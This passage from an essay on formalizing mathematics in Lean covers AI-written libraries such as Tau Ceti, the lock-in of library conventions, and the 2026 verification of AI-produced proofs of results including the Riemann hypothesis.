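AI can supply definitions quickly. Rammal and colleagues extracted more than 45,000 definitions and theorems from their 26 textbooks. A newer library, Tau Ceti, which contains Axiom's statement, is meant to make such material reusable. People write its roadmaps and code-review rules, while AI systems write and review the code. The AI reviewers check for definitions that are too narrow, missing API lemmas and theorems that are true for trivial reasons. The project also asks agents not to take tasks that others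 have claimed, and it gives priority to students' projects. Both policies would have helped the sphere-packing team in January.

Tau Ceti's organizers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and hope to establish trust by proving many theorems with them. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that its statement is right. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean would not accept a proof. This test is less likely to catch definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list included every group, proving that every simple group is on the list would be trivial.

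### Early choices that are hard to undo

Everyone who builds on a library also inherits other people's decisions. DeDeo and Duede point out that mathematicians writing in ordinary language can tolerate several conventions at once, while the definitions in a library must fit together exactly. Communities often formalize a subject for the first time as part of a showpiece project. Later theorems depend on the definitions chosen for that project, and each one makes them harder to change. Someone formalizing a new paper may then have to use definitions that don't suit its ideas, so the formal proof mixes the paper's argument with the library's conventions.

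This happened on a small scale in the sphere-packing project. The team chose its contours to suit Mathlib's theorem for rectangles, which made the eigenfunction proof harder.

Conventions can also change what a theorem means. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 because it requires division to give an answer for every pair of numbers. Kontorovich considers the statement that for every ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. It is meant to express that 1/N becomes as small as we like, but in Lean, choosing N = 0 proves it immediately.

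The same kind of convention could have made the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis false in Lean. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, is zero only at certain known points and at points with real part ½. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one. If that value had been 0, the point 1 would have been a counterexample. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function for Mathlib, worked out the value and found that it isn't 0.

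Christian Szegedy, who led the team developing Gauss, told Kontorovich that such mistakes don't matter much because mathematics corrects itself. Anyone who tried to use the faulty statement about 1/N to show that 1/n tends to 0 would soon get stuck and fix it. Mathematicians have revised many concepts this way. For example, they defined open sets first on the real line, then using balls in spaces that have a notion of distance, and finally using axioms that don't involve distance.

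Kontorovich still wants to check formal statements himself, with good reason. Szegedy's argument works best for lemmas that other proofs use. People may believe a final theorem because Lean has checked it, without ever building anything on it that would expose a mistake in its statement.

Mathlib's maintainers do revise earlier decisions. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a deprecation system that lets people phase out old parts of the library instead of removing them without warning. This makes it easy to rename a lemma, but changing a definition can require repairs to hundreds of proofs. AI agents can do much of that work. Tau Ceti checks for a new version of Mathlib every hour, and its agents fix whatever the update breaks.

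Tau Ceti also follows Mathlib on every design question, so a poor choice in Mathlib spreads to a second library. Lock-in will probably become easier to escape for maintained code. Abandoned code adds little to lock-in, because it can stay on an old version of Lean forever without holding anyone back.

### Publishing proofs with Lean code

By late 2026, new AI-produced proofs of major results often came with a Lean version, and mathematicians had begun to rely on it:

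| Result | Released in 2026 | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes blow-up, by OpenAI | September | Mostly incomprehensible | Yes, but it doesn't match the written proof |
| OpenAI's collection of open problems | October | Most are very hard to read | Code for about 45 percent of the papers |
| Euler blow-up | 20 November | Readable | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | None released | Yes, 17 million lines |

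The Navier-Stokes and Euler equations describe how fluids move, with and without viscosity respectively. "Blow-up" means that a smooth flow develops a singularity in finite time. Avigad and colleagues write that there seems to be little doubt about OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, because of the Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the written proof does not correspond to the Lean proof. Lean has therefore verified the theorem but not the written argument.

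The October collection shows the risk of assuming that Lean code settles everything. Buzzard counted 722 papers in it, while Torres cites a count of 377 results, perhaps because some results have several papers. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard expected most of the code to pass proper tests once somebody ran them.

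People can run those tests without following the mathematics. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports checking all the Lean proofs in the collection for internal consistency without understanding any of them.

The Riemann hypothesis was a far bigger test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in a generalized form with Claude and released the proof only as Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that it is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it proves the original hypothesis. They based this on four checks:

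- Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof, which could no longer run any malicious code.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he created con-leche after the summer's bugs in the Lean kernel. These checks were much more thorough than the ones the sphere-packing maintainers describe from February, which relied on Lean's own kernel.

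This is very strong evidence that Lean can serve as a standard of correctness. Within about a day, experts declared full confidence in a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, before anyone could explain the proof. They could do this partly because the hypothesis needs few definitions and Mathlib had all of them. A proof of the Hodge conjecture would take longer to certify, because people would first have to agree on those 10,000 lines.

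### What people still wanted to read

The certification ends by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the proof. McBurnett quotes a blunter remark from Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge initially said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

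In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were. He put the Euler proof first because people could read it and it also had a Lean version. A stronger Navier-Stokes result, whose proof was readable but incomplete, came second, and the Riemann hypothesis came last. In September, after Tristan Buckmaster explained the ideas of an earlier Lean-checked proof over the phone, Tao (2026) called the conversation "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI.

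*Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August essay by Tao (2026), describes what has to happen after a proof is verified. The author has to explain it, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and eventually somebody has to work it into the standard theory. Tao adds that a text can be too polished. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where to slow down. AI-written prose often removes these signs. Gauss's code gave a separate proof even to 4 = 2 + 2, so a reader can't judge a step's importance by whether it has its own lemma.

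De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people can't share and understand is not a proof at all. Their objection is about the word "proof" and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts more weight on reliability because it supports science and civilization. His view is understandable, since the referees of his Kepler proof gave up. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians now get credit for new proofs. Demand for human-readable proofs has clearly survived the arrival of Lean versions and may have grown.

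### Lean between machines

A language that people struggle to read could still be useful to AI systems. Kontorovich calculates that a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 1,000-step argument correctly about 0.004 percent of the time. If Lean rejects each faulty step, the system can try again before the error spreads. An agent can also use another agent's lemma without trusting that agent. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked this way, choosing tasks from a shared map of formal statements.

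There is less evidence of exchange between separate projects. The Lean and Mathlib communities note that Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so its 17 million lines had to include everything else the proof needed. Axiom's use of Tau Ceti is a more promising example, but one theorem in one library doesn't establish a common practice.

AI systems can also work with ordinary mathematical writing. Gauss started its 24-dimensional proof from a published paper. According to Torres, on the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it, apparently without needing a Lean version. Lean's advantage for communication between machines is that the recipient can check a result with certainty, but systems may keep using ordinary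 language for plans, ideas and criticism.

### Thinking and teaching in Lean

Kontorovich makes the best case for Lean in teaching. He argues that explaining a proof only in words is like teaching chess by reading out the moves without showing the board. Lean shows the current assumptions and the remaining goal after every step. He has taught real analysis as a kind of video game in Lean, and Patrick Massot has developed a version of Lean that reads almost like English. Kontorovich doesn't report whether students learned more this way. He also warns that Mathlib's definitions are often too general for beginners, so students who use Lean in class may still not learn the library's language.

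Hariharan wanted to learn Viazovska's proof by formalizing it, which is another way Lean can help people think. But this benefit comes from writing the proof, and reading finished code may teach much less. Kontorovich imagines texts that let readers move between an overview and the formal details as needed. *How to Build a Formal Mathematical Library* suggests a different compromise, in which libraries express mathematics formally but don't require a machine to check every proof, so that their authors can put communication first.

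For research, Kontorovich proposes comparing the time it takes to discover and formalize a result with the time it takes to discover it and write it up in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system. He expects nearly everyone to switch once formalizing is faster, as mathematicians took up LaTeX around 1990 when it began to save them time. In September 2025 he thought formalizing took perhaps 10 or 100 times as long.

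AI has probably reduced that ratio a great deal since then, though nobody seems to have measured it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI and Lean to verify and improve his own papers, and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model. He chose Lean mainly because of Mathlib, so the shared library is attracting people who don't specialize in formalization.

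Mathematicians had to learn LaTeX to benefit from it, but an AI system can now write the Lean version of their proofs for them. Lean code could therefore accompany most new papers even if few of their authors work in Lean. Kontorovich fears a divide between mathematicians who work formally and those who don't. To avoid that divide, authors would at least have to read Lean statements well enough to tell whether the AI has proved the theorem they meant.
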